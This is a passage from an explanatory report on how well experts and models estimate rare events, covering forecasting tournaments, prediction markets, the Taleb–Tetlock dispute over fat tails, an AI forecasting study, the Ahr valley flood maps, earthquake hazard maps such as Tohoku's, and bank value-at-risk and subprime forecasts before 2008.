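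Pushing helps because a group usually knows more than any of its members. Suppose five people each have a different reason to think a war unlikely, and each says 10%. Somebody who knew all five reasons would go lower, but the average stays at 10%. If all five are relying on the same reason, the average needs no correction. The result is therefore a reason to suspect that a small average from a varied panel is too high, but not a reason to lower a single expert's number, because individuals are often overconfident and need the opposite correction.

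The record has too few outcomes to show whether the correction works for very small probabilities. It contains a million forecasts, but they cover only a little over 500 questions. If 500 questions had all been about events with a true chance of 0.1%, there would have been a 61% chance that none of the events happened. At a true chance of 0.01%, it would have been 95%. Anyone who uses the correction to turn 1% into 0.1% is assuming that what worked for ordinary questions also works for extreme ones.

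There is better evidence that good forecasters can make fine distinctions. When researchers rounded forecasts to the middle of seven equal categories, the superforecasters' Brier scores got 10.4% worse, while those of untrained people got only 0.5% worse. This rounding turns a 1% forecast into 7%. But the result didn't depend on extreme forecasts, so it reflects precision across the whole scale.

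Mellers and colleagues also report that these methods made amateurs' forecasts 30% more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. Subject knowledge may even lead specialists to overestimate some probabilities. Karger and colleagues say that specialists tend to raise more false alarms about events that their own theories predict. They also cite Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* as evidence that people struggle to beat even simple extrapolation from past trends.

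### What the price of a long shot measures

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Many observers read the price as a probability, so they take a price of 3 cents to mean a 3% chance. For rare events, that reading can be badly wrong even if every trader's beliefs are accurate.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens within a year, and everyone thinks the disaster is practically impossible. At a price of 3 cents, a trader who bets against it has to put up 97 cents to make 3 cents, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4% and the market pays no interest on the stake, the trader would earn more by leaving the money in the bank. The price could therefore stay near 4 cents even though nobody expects the disaster. Racetrack bettors also tend to overpay for long shots, perhaps because they enjoy the chance of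 a big win.

Contracts on the worst catastrophes have the opposite problem, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Nobody therefore has a financial reason to buy one, however likely they think extinction is. For questions that take months or years to settle, Karger and colleagues note that asking forecasters directly has tended to work better than using a market.

Market prices are a poor guide to whether experts overestimate rare events. Most traders are not specialists in the event, and their prices, like insurance premiums, reflect more than beliefs about how likely it is.

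### Taleb and Tetlock on how bad an event is

All of these tests treat an event as something that either happens or doesn't. Nassim Taleb thinks we can learn almost nothing about catastrophes from such forecasts, because what matters is the size of the losses. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the Good Judgment Project, disagrees. The two tried to write a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it, and they have argued in print since.

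Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the case mathematically. Let X be the size of a loss and K a threshold, such as a million deaths. A yes-or-no forecast gives P(X > K), the chance of passing the threshold. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term counts every such event as if it were exactly as bad as the threshold. The second adds the excess above the threshold, and with fat tails it can be much larger than the first.

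Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills more than a million people, and the chance of its death toll exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 3, the average pandemic above the threshold kills 1.5 million people, and the expected toll is 15,000 deaths a year. If α is 1.1, the average is 11 million and the expected toll is 110,000 a year. A perfect forecaster asked only whether a pandemic will pass the threshold that year would give 1% in both cases.

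If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is well below 1 for pandemics. The true average is finite because a pandemic can't kill more people than exist, but it would depend almost entirely on the largest pandemics, for which there is hardly any data.

Fat tails also magnify errors when someone uses a probability to estimate the size of an event, as a planner does when choosing the height of a levee. With an α of 2, a tenfold error in the probability becomes roughly a threefold error in the size. With an α of 0.5, it becomes a hundredfold error. A forecaster could therefore estimate the chance of a disaster reasonably well and still be far off about how large a disaster to prepare for.

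Taleb favours making institutions robust enough to survive shocks that nobody can predict. This is very expensive, as Karger and colleagues point out. Tetlock's main reply is that governments therefore can't do it for every threat, and have to estimate probabilities to choose between threats. Taleb and colleagues doubt that better estimates would help with such choices. They ask whether revising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

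Tetlock and his co-authors also asked how Taleb's strategies for hedging against extreme losses had performed, and Taleb and his co-authors asked why such good forecasters aren't rich. Neither answer would do much to settle the dispute. A fund that profits from rare crashes has had only a few crashes to profit from, so its record, like everyone else's, contains too few outcomes.

Taleb's argument is sound for a forecast at a single threshold but weaker against forecasts at many. Karger and colleagues propose quantile questions about death tolls, at chances such as 50%, 25%, 1% and 0.1%. Someone who answers enough of these questions has described most of the distribution, including how fast the risk falls as the toll rises. Beyond the last threshold, the shape of the tail is still a guess. Taleb's argument also matters little for human extinction, where the size of the loss hardly varies.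 It matters much more for a vaguer event such as "a catastrophe", which could mean a thousand deaths or a billion.

### When better forecasters have worse tails

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger reported an experimental result that supports part of Taleb's argument. They asked AI language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. For each quantity, a model gave five values. It thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below the lowest value and a 10% chance of exceeding the highest.

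Some of the quantities came from a computer strategy game in which an empire might grow for a long time and then lose a war. At the shortest range, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy across 28 models. At the longest range, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42. But when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the same games and graded the forecasts with the Brier score, more capable models did better even at long range, with a correlation of 0.45.

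Almost all the error was in the highest forecast values. More capable models were better at detecting the accelerating growth and raised their highest values to follow it, while their lowest values hardly changed. When the growth stopped, the highest values were far above the actual outcome. A score based on one threshold mostly misses this error because it records only which side of the threshold the outcome fell on.

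To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them. The correlation was −0.62. In a comparison set with steady growth and the same kind of sudden drop, it was +0.61, so a crash alone doesn't produce the effect. The effect also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis, hyperinflation, and 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962. It didn't appear for influenza, which rises less steeply.

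This error means overestimating the chance of an extreme outcome in an epidemic, or how long a house-price boom will last. In the measles data, the capable models' high values came closer to the actual peaks but were much too high for the many ordinary seasons. A health official who cares mainly about the worst outbreaks might still prefer them.

Knowing what the data described didn't reliably improve the models' forecasts. When the researchers named the country and start date of the COVID-19 data, the more capable models were again more accurate than the less capable ones. For hyperinflation, naming the country made no difference, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, one model's output mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was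 about seven million times too high.

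## The record in floods and earthquakes

Hydrologists and seismologists have estimated the odds of extreme events for thousands of places, many of which have since had floods or earthquakes. They usually calculate these odds from a model fitted to past measurements rather than estimating them by intuition. An error can come from a short or incomplete record, the model's assumptions, or the experts' judgment about which records and assumptions to use.

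### Estimating a 100-year flood

A river's 100-year flood is the flow that its yearly peak has a 1% chance of exceeding. To estimate it, a hydrologist takes the highest flow from each year on record, chooses a type of probability curve, and fits it to those peaks. Many gauges have only a few decades of data, and about three in four 30-year records contain no 100-year flood, so the hydrologist usually has to extrapolate from smaller floods.

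On average this method understates the danger, even when applied correctly. Suppose a river's yearly peaks follow a bell curve. The true 1% level is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average peak, where the standard deviation measures how much the peaks vary. The hydrologist must estimate both the average and the standard deviation from the record, so their estimate of the 1% level will be somewhat too high or too low. If it is half a standard deviation too low, the river has a 3.4% chance of exceeding it each year. If it is half a standard deviation too high, the chance is 0.24%. These two chances average 1.8%, even though the errors are the same size, because the chance can rise from 1% by much more than it can fall.

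For a record of n years, the average chance of crossing the estimated 1% line is

P(T > 2.326 / √(1 + 1/n))

where T follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are fatter when n is small. For a 0.1% line, 3.090 replaces 2.326.

| Years of record | True chance of crossing the estimated 1% line | True chance of crossing the estimated 0.1% line |
| --- | --- | --- |
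| 10 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.14% |

If hydrologists estimated flood levels from 10 years of data on each of many such rivers, floods would exceed the 1% levels nearly three times as often as intended, and the 0.1% levels about eight times as often.

Hydrologists can correct for this by drawing the line higher. With 10 years of data, a line 2.96 standard deviations above the estimated average brings the average chance back to 1%. This is called the expected-probability correction, and *Estimating Flood Frequency and Average Annual Damage* defends the US Army Corps of Engineers' use of it. The corrected line will usually be above the true 1% level, so critics can fairly call it too cautious for most rivers. But floods will cross such lines at the right rate overall, as calibration requires. It therefore matters whether a hydrologist's figure includes the correction,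 especially if the record is short.

Real floods don't follow a bell curve, and hydrologists don't know exactly which curve fits them. This can cause much larger errors than the ones in the table.

### The Ahr valley in July 2021

In mid-July 2021, heavy rain flooded parts of western Germany and its neighbours. More than 180 people died in Germany, 134 of them in the valley of the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine. The flood there was far larger than the extreme flood shown on the official map.

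The gauge at Altenahr had measured the Ahr continuously since 1946, and its highest reading before 2021 was 236 cubic metres per second, in June 2016. The 2021 flood destroyed the gauge before the peak, which researchers later put at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic metres per second. Researchers had used old high-water marks to estimate that a flood in 1804 reached about 1,090 cubic metres per second and one in 1910 about 500. The state's environment agency left both floods out of its official estimate of the 100-year flood because they came before the continuous record, according to *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023).

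In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (2022), Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues calculated how much difference this made. They fitted the type of curve the agency uses to the 74 years of gauge data up to 2019, then refitted it with five earlier floods included. They assumed that the 2021 peak was the same as that of 1804.

| | Gauge data only | With five earlier floods |
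| --- | --- | --- |
| 100-year flood (cubic metres per second) | 227 | 315 |
| 1,000-year flood (cubic metres per second) | 322 | 609 |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years |

The curve fitted the gauge data very well, so a hydrologist who checked only the fit would have had no reason to doubt it. But it had a thin tail, so its estimate of the 1,000-year flood flow was only 42% higher than that of the 100-year flood. With the older floods included, the 1,000-year flow was 93% higher.

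The official map of extreme floods used a flow 1.26 times that of the 100-year flood. Based on the gauge data, this flow is 286 cubic metres per second and has a return period of 419 years. The floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 all exceeded it within 218 years. If the return period were really 419 years, the chance of three or more such floods in 218 years would be less than 2%. This calculation overstates the evidence against the 419-year figure a little, because a period chosen to start and end with a flood will contain too many floods for its length. Vorogushyn and colleagues partly allowed for this by extending the series back beyond 1804.

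Their improved estimate is still hard to believe. If a flood like that of 2021 came once in 8,700 years on average, two in 218 years would be extraordinary. They suspect the river has two kinds of flood with different causes. Most yearly peaks came in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 came in summer. Ordinary winter floods make up most of the data and so largely determine the curve, but they provide little information about rare summer storms.

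Sediments provide older evidence. Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) reports traces in the valley floor of the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021, and of another in about the late 5th century. The researchers judged from the deposits that all four were of comparable intensity. "Comparable" is a loose standard here, because the peak flow in 1910 was only about half that in 1804 or 2021. On the curve that includes the older floods, a flow like that of 1910 has a return period of about 500 years, which would mean three floods at least that large in 1,500 years. The sediments roughly agree with that curve for floods of this size, though not for floods as large as those of 1804 and 2021.

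The hydrologists underestimated the danger mainly because they used only the gauge record. That was a judgment, though an understandable one. German guidance recommended including historical floods but didn't require it for hazard maps. Converting old flood marks into flows takes a lot of work, and people have since straightened many rivers and built reservoirs on them. The hydrologists also assumed that one curve describes every flood, which made the error worse.

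Climate change may add to the underestimate, because even a perfect record of past floods could give too low a chance of future ones. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that warming of 1.2 °C had made rainfall like that of July 2021 between 1.2 and 9 times as likely. In their own simulations, a further 2 °C of warming increased the rainfall by 18% and the flood peak at Altenahr by 39%.

The official maps mattered because planners use them to decide whom to evacuate. Of the 134 people who died, 69 lived in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where the official map of extreme floods showed relatively little danger to built-up areas. Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated a repeat of the 1804 flood, and it covered almost the same area as the 2021 flood. They recommend that the maps show both the largest reliably documented flood and a 1,000-year flood, but say they can only speculate about whether better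 maps would have changed what happened.

### Flood maps and flooded residents in the United States

The Ahr valley gets attention because it flooded, so it can't show whether flood maps usually understate the risk. A comparison across a whole country is a fairer test. *Estimates of present and future flood risk in the conterminous United States* (Wing et al., 2018) used a single model with a resolution of 30 metres to cover the 48 adjoining states. It estimated that nearly 41 million people lived in areas with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding. The official maps of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put only 13 million there.

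Most of this gap seems to come from missing maps rather than bad estimates of the 100-year flood. In *Population grows in US floodplains* (Physics World, 2018), Oliver Wing said that FEMA's maps covered only about 60% of the land and tended to focus on the larger streams. Where FEMA hasn't mapped a stream, no expert has underestimated the risk, but a homeowner may take the blank area to mean that the house is safe. When an expert says that few people are at risk, it helps to ask how much of the country they looked at.

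The comparison also tests one model against another rather than against actual floods. In the earth-science magazine Eos, Wing's team accepted that a national model may lose a little local accuracy, but reported that its skill came within 90% of that of detailed local models. A threefold difference for the whole country is therefore hard to dismiss, though an engineer with good measurements of one river might still estimate its flood risk more accurately than the national model does.

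Residents can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk of a flood, as many New York homeowners did after Hurricane Sandy. Botzen and colleagues found that worry, trust and how easily a flood came to mind all affected how people perceived the risk. But FEMA's map probably understated the risk in part of the New York floodplain, so a hydrologist who used the map to correct residents there would have given them an estimate that was too low.

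Botzen and colleagues suggest that people don't protect their homes partly because they underestimate the damage a flood would do. A town could have both this problem and the one on the Ahr if its map showed too small a flood and its residents underestimated what even that flood would cost.

### What an earthquake hazard map claims

For each place, an earthquake hazard map gives a strength of shaking and the chance that the ground will shake harder than that over some period. It doesn't show when earthquakes will happen. Many building codes use the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. That level has a return period of 475 years, because 1 − e^(−50/475) is about 0.10.

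To make such a map, seismologists use one model to estimate where earthquakes can occur, how often and at what sizes. They use a second to estimate how hard each possible earthquake would shake each place, then add up the chances. Most maps combine many versions of these models, weighted by how much the mapmakers trust them.

Testing the earthquake hazard estimate for a single town would take thousands of years of measurements, so researchers test many places at once. *Territorial exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard from ShakeMap data* (Cito, Vitale and Iervolino, 2024) calls this "trading of time for space". If a map shows the level of shaking that each of 1,000 towns has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, about 100 of them should have stronger shaking during that time. If 300 do, the map's levels were probably too low, and if only 10 do, they were probably too high.

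As with the tornado maps, the places don't provide fully independent tests, because one earthquake can shake hundreds of towns. Suppose all 1,000 towns are near the same fault, which has a 10% chance of breaking in 50 years and would shake every town beyond the mapped level. Although the map is exactly right, in nine such periods out of ten no town will be shaken beyond that level, and the map will seem far too cautious. In the tenth, every town will be, and people will say the experts missed the danger. Real countries have many faults, which weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, simulated earthquakes using the same assumptions as the map they were testing. The average of the simulated histories matched the map, but individual histories differed widely, and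 rare large earthquakes caused much stronger shaking than the map showed.

### Tohoku and other earthquakes that the maps missed

The best-known miss is the magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku coast on 11 March 2011. Its tsunami went over 10-metre sea walls, killed over 19,000 people and crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) examines why the Japanese government's experts hadn't expected it. The 2010 hazard map gave the area less than a 0.1% chance of shaking that strong within 30 years, or less than once in 30,000 years on average.

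The experts gave a 99% chance to an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 off part of the same coast within 30 years. But they thought the largest earthquakes there would have magnitudes between 7 and 8, which in effect ruled out the magnitude 9 earthquake that occurred. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 150 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.5.

Their reasoning came from a pattern that two seismologists had published in 1980. Earthquakes occur at ocean trenches as one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another. All the known magnitude 9 earthquakes had happened where the sinking plate was young and moving fast. This made physical sense, because a young plate is more buoyant and should press harder against the plate above it. The plate off Tohoku didn't fit the pattern, so seismologists assumed that the segments of the trench would break one at a time, but in 2011 five of them broke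 together.

The pattern came from a small sample. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. Seismologists had treated the largest known earthquake at each trench as the largest possible there, much as a river specialist who had seen no great flood in 30 years might assume that none could happen.

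A false theory isn't enough to show that the experts underestimated the risk, which would require their figure to have been lower than the available evidence warranted. Here, though, there was plenty of evidence against the theory before 2011:

- The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 had a magnitude of 9.3 at a trench where the theory allowed about 8, and with newer data the pattern vanished.
- In 2001, researchers had described deposits from a huge tsunami that struck the Tohoku area in 869.
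- Satellite measurements showed that strain was building up along the trench much faster than the mapmakers had assumed.

Stein and colleagues explain that the mapmakers hadn't yet fully taken these findings into account. The failure to anticipate the Tohoku earthquake was therefore one of judgment as well as of data and theory. Three independent lines of evidence should at least have led the experts to give a magnitude 9 earthquake some probability, though it is easier to see in hindsight which findings mattered.

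The same mistake affected the tsunami defences, because experts used a similar approach to forecast the largest tsunami and engineers designed the defences from those forecasts. A tsunami's run-up height is typically about twice the slip on the fault, so assuming too small an earthquake means planning for too small a wave. This supports Synolakis and Kânoğlu's argument that Fukushima's low risk estimate resulted from underestimating the earthquake. In Kamaishi, which had a $1.6 billion breakwater, 935 people died. Many of them had time to leave after the warnings but trusted the defences to keep them safe.

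Other maps missed large earthquakes for similar reasons. The 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, which killed more than 80,000 people, occurred on a fault that the mapmakers considered low-hazard because it had been quiet recently. Measurements showed the ground moving by only 1 to 3 millimetres a year, but over 500 to 1,000 years that builds up enough strain for a magnitude 7 earthquake. The map for Haiti before its 2010 earthquake also relied too much on recent activity. *Why is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia et al., 2017) gives the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia, as another example.

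The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, shook the city harder than its hazard map implied any earthquake would in 10,000 years. It was an aftershock of an earthquake on a fault that nobody had recognised. Standard hazard maps count only the largest earthquake in each cluster, so they leave out the risk from aftershocks by design. A resident who assumes such a map shows the total risk will underestimate that risk, even if the seismologists did everything else correctly.

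Stein and colleagues also cite work by Wyss, Kossobokov and Nekrasova on large earthquakes since a global hazard map was published in 1999. The shaking was often much stronger than the map showed, especially in the largest earthquakes, which killed many more people than expected. But they concede that the method is biased against the maps, because it leaves out all the places where little or no shaking occurred. In the earlier example of 1,000 towns, about 100 should exceed their mapped level in 50 years if the map is accurate. A researcher who visited only those 100 would find the mapped level too low in every town.

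Robert Geller, one of Stein's co-authors, pointed out that every earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck a place with a relatively low probability on the map, and he argued for discarding the method. In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied that the critics had confused observations of earthquakes with calculations of ground motion. A map of shaking can give a low chance to each of many areas and still be consistent with an earthquake in one of them. This is a good reason not to judge the method by a list of disasters, but it doesn't justify the assumption that a magnitude 9 earthquake couldn't happen off Tohoku.

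### Maps that predict more shaking than people recorded

Earthquake hazard maps usually seem too pessimistic when researchers check all the places on them instead of only those near large earthquakes. *California Historical Intensity Mapping Project (CHIMP)* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2020) compiled 162 years of reports of shaking in California and found less shaking than the hazard maps implied. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compared results from five places.

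| Place | Years of observations | Map's return period | Sites that should have exceeded the map | Sites that did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 162 | 475 years | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

Salditch and colleagues report that, in simulations, a map with roughly correct assumptions is as likely to be too low as too high on this test. If so, the chance of all five maps being too high by luck is only 1 in 32. Japan's map is one of the five, although Japan is also where the most famous underestimate occurred. A map can overstate the shaking in most places and still understate it badly in a few.

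Much of this apparent overprediction comes from how researchers compare hazard maps with historical records. The maps give ground acceleration, which nobody had instruments to measure before about 1900. Older records describe what people felt and which buildings fell, and experts turn these reports into a rating called seismic intensity. To compare the two, researchers convert the maps' acceleration into intensity. Their equations work well for typical shaking, but the rare shaking on hazard maps comes mostly from unusually strong ground motion, for which the equations give too high an intensity. Correcting this in California shrank the gap between the maps and the records by 40 to 70%.

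Old records also miss some of the smaller earthquakes, and allowing for that reduced the Californian gap by 10 to 15%. Mapmakers usually publish the mean of their alternative models, which is higher than the median because a few models give very high values. Using the median reduced the gap by about another 10%. The mean may not be a mistake, though, because averaging over the possibilities is the usual way to get a single probability when experts don't know which model is right. Hydrologists similarly raise their flood lines to allow for a short record.

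Salditch and colleagues conclude that no evidence shows a systematic problem with the maps, which seems slightly too generous. If the correction removes 40 to 70% of California's gap of about 23 percentage points, roughly 7 to 13 points remain, and the other adjustments may be too small to close it. California may also have had fewer earthquakes in the past 162 years than its long-term average, as the 2020 study suggested, in which case the map could be right.

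Measurements from instruments avoid the conversion problem. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, used 143 Italian stations that had recorded earthquakes for up to about 50 years. They counted how often the shaking exceeded the levels on three different hazard maps. To find out what each map implied, they simulated 500,000 possible 50-year histories, allowing for earthquakes that shook several stations and for times when a station wasn't working. The results for peak acceleration on Italy's official map were typical:

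| Return period of the mapped level | Times the shaking exceeded it | Range expected if the map is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 years | 46 | 76 to 140 |
| 475 years | 8 | 4 to 19 |
| 975 years | 4 | 1 to 11 |
| 2,475 years | 2 | 0 to 5 |

For the 50-year levels, eight of the nine comparisons across the three maps showed too little shaking for the map to be right. The conversion equations can't explain this. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that the way seismologists remove aftershocks from their catalogues may be partly responsible, or that some recordings are still missing.

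Nearly all the comparisons at the rarer levels were consistent with the maps, but this is weak support. At the 475-year level, the official map implied about 11 cases. If the true chance had been half as high, the stations would have recorded five or six on average, which is still within the range expected if the map were right. The test therefore shows that the maps were too high for common shaking, but not whether they were right about the rare shaking that engineers worry about most.

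Cito and colleagues used estimates of shaking across almost the whole of Italy from 2008 to 2019. About 21% of the area should have exceeded its 50-year level, but only 3 to 6% did. For the 475-year level, 2.5% should have and less than 1% did. But twelve years is a short time, and a single large earthquake could have changed the result. When the researchers raised their estimates of shaking to the upper end of the uncertainty, the share of the area above the 50-year level was as high as 17% for one of the maps.

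A newer test found no clear overall error in either direction. *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania* (Manea, Danciu and colleagues, 2025) compared the European map, one of the three maps in the Italian study, with about 300 years of shaking in 12 cities. In Bucharest, the ground's acceleration exceeded a fifth of that of gravity five times in 322 years. According to the map, the chance of at least that many was about 10%. The map's estimates seemed somewhat too high along the Carpathian Mountains and somewhat too low far from them. But a single underground source causes most of the region's strong earthquakes, so the results from the 12 cities aren't independent.

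The evidence from all these places gives little reason to raise the figures on a typical hazard map, and some reason to lower the ones for common shaking. It doesn't justify lowering the figure for an earthquake larger than any on record, because the tests include hardly any such earthquakes.

### Parkfield and earthquakes that are "due"

Experts can also be too confident that an earthquake will happen. Near Parkfield, California, the San Andreas fault had produced an earthquake of about magnitude 6 roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In 1985, the US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that the next one would come before 1993. It didn't come until 2004, and some seismologists doubt that it was the earthquake predicted.

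The Parkfield forecast shows how a theory can inflate a probability, although the earthquake it predicted was not a rare event. If earthquakes at Parkfield came at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of one in the eight years from 1985 to the start of 1993 would be 1 − e^(−8/22), or about 30%. Assuming a regular schedule raised this to 95%. A gap of 38 years or more, like the one that ended in 2004, would happen 18% of the time if earthquakes were random. If the dates instead followed a bell curve narrow enough to justify the 95%, the chance of waiting until 2004 would be less than one in a billion.

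The same idea contributed to the failure in Japan. The mapmakers assumed that parts of a fault break at fairly regular intervals, so a part that has been quiet for a long time is due for an earthquake. They therefore put the highest hazard along the Nankai Trough, south of the area that broke in 2011. Stein and colleagues cite two studies in which Kagan and Jackson found that this approach did not identify the locations of future earthquakes significantly better than assuming they occur at random on the faults.

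If the assumption is wrong, seismologists who rely on it will overestimate the risk in places where an earthquake seems due and tend to underestimate it elsewhere, even if they are right about how many earthquakes the country will have. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend testing every hazard map against a simpler one that spreads the hazard evenly across the region. Until a map has passed such a test, residents of both supposedly safe towns and supposedly due ones should probably assume a risk somewhat closer to the regional average than the map shows.

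## The record in financial crashes

A large bank can check one of its risk estimates every trading day, whereas a seismologist may have to wait centuries to learn whether a hazard map was right. The bank's estimate, called value at risk, is the loss it has only a 1% chance of exceeding on the next trading day. Like the height of a 100-year flood, it is a quantile. If a bank estimates its value at risk as $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. These days are called exceedances, and a bank with too many or too few probably has a faulty model.

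Banks mostly estimate value at risk from the recent past. In the most common method, a bank takes the daily movements of markets over the last few years, works out the gain or loss each would cause on its current holdings, and ranks the results from worst to best. With 750 days of data, value at risk is roughly the eighth-largest loss.

### Too few bad days, then too many

Before 2007, banks' losses exceeded these estimates much less often than they should have. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Each bank's losses should have exceeded its estimate on about five days in 500 trading days, but only one bank had more than three such days. Nearly all of these days fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a big American hedge fund almost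 collapsed. The losses on those days were also far larger than the estimates. At two banks, they exceeded the value at risk by more than two standard deviations on average, which would almost never happen if daily results followed a bell curve.

The shortage was even greater in Canada. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) calculated that the country's six largest banks should have had 74 exceedances in 7,354 trading days, but found only two.

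Part of the shortage comes from how banks report their results. The daily profit figure includes fees and commissions, while value at risk covers only losses on the bank's holdings. Suppose a bank correctly estimates its value at risk at $10 million and earns $3 million a day in fees. Its holdings must then lose more than $13 million for the day to count as an exceedance. If the losses follow a bell curve, that happens on only 0.12% of days, or about nine times in 7,354. Fees can therefore hide most of the expected exceedances, though in this example more than two would remain. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) warn that tests using such figures can lead people to accept faulty models.

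Banks also had reasons to be cautious. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, points to supervisors' asymmetric penalties. A bank that is penalized more for setting its risk estimate too low than too high will tend to set it high, whatever its staff believe.

The pattern reversed in the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceedances, which are days when losses exceed the VaR estimate. After that, three banks had exceedances on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. The exceedances also came in clusters.

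Over the whole period, the exceedance rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. Someone who checked only this overall rate would have approved those four models as well calibrated, although they had overstated the risk for years and then badly understated it.

The models reacted too slowly because the banks based them on one to five years of market history. Suppose a bank uses 750 days of data and its daily results suddenly become three times as variable. On the first day of the crisis, the chance that its loss exceeds its value at risk is 22%, not 1%. A month later, only 21 of the 750 days come from the crisis, and the chance is still about 19%. After six months it is about 6%.

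A simpler model did better than the banks' own models. Its risk estimates were based only on how much a bank's profits had recently varied, with more weight on the latest days, and not on what the bank owned. It still produced too many exceedances during the crisis, but fewer than the banks' models, and its exceedances did not cluster. However, its risk estimates rose too much after a single bad day.

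James, Valenzuela and Zer (2014) found that different risk models give similar answers in calm periods and increasingly different ones when markets are in distress. Agreement among several models in a calm year is therefore not reassuring, because it may arise only from their use of the same calm data.

### The analysts who gave the collapse a 5% chance

Value at risk covers a single day, but the 2008 crisis grew out of slower losses on American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks bundled thousands of these loans into securities and sold them in slices. The lowest slices took the first losses, so the top ones, rated AAA, seemed very safe. Of the 6,137 mortgage securities that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had rated AAA between 1978 and 2004, only 0.07% had defaulted.

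That record contained much less information than its size suggests, because it included no large nationwide fall in house prices, which would hurt nearly all the securities at once. The 6,137 securities were therefore closer to a single observation than to 6,137 independent ones.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) read the reports that banks and rating agencies had written in the years before the crisis to find out what they had missed. They split the problem in two. If f is the rate of foreclosure and p is the price of houses, then

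df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and the second is how fast prices change. An analyst who got either one wrong could fail to foresee the crisis.

Most of the banks' analysts got the first one right. Few of their loan records came from places where prices had fallen, but they could compare cities where prices had risen by different amounts. Since the loans began, prices had risen 88% in Bakersfield, California, where 2% of borrowers were behind on their payments, and only 6% in Greeley, Colorado, where 20% were behind. One bank's 2006 charts, extended to a 20% fall in prices, would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would be behind and 4% of the money would be lost by May 2008. The actual figures for a comparable group of loans were 39% and 4.3%, and most of the losses were still to come.

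In August 2005, analysts at one bank also gave probabilities for the path of house prices. Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* quotes a passage that names the bank as Lehman Brothers and gives the losses it forecast.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Forecast loss on the loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1 to 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 1 to 6% |
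| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | 1 to 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years, prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. The implied losses on comparable loans were 17% to 22%. The analysts had described the collapse almost exactly, but they gave it a 5% probability and didn't discuss what it would mean for investors.

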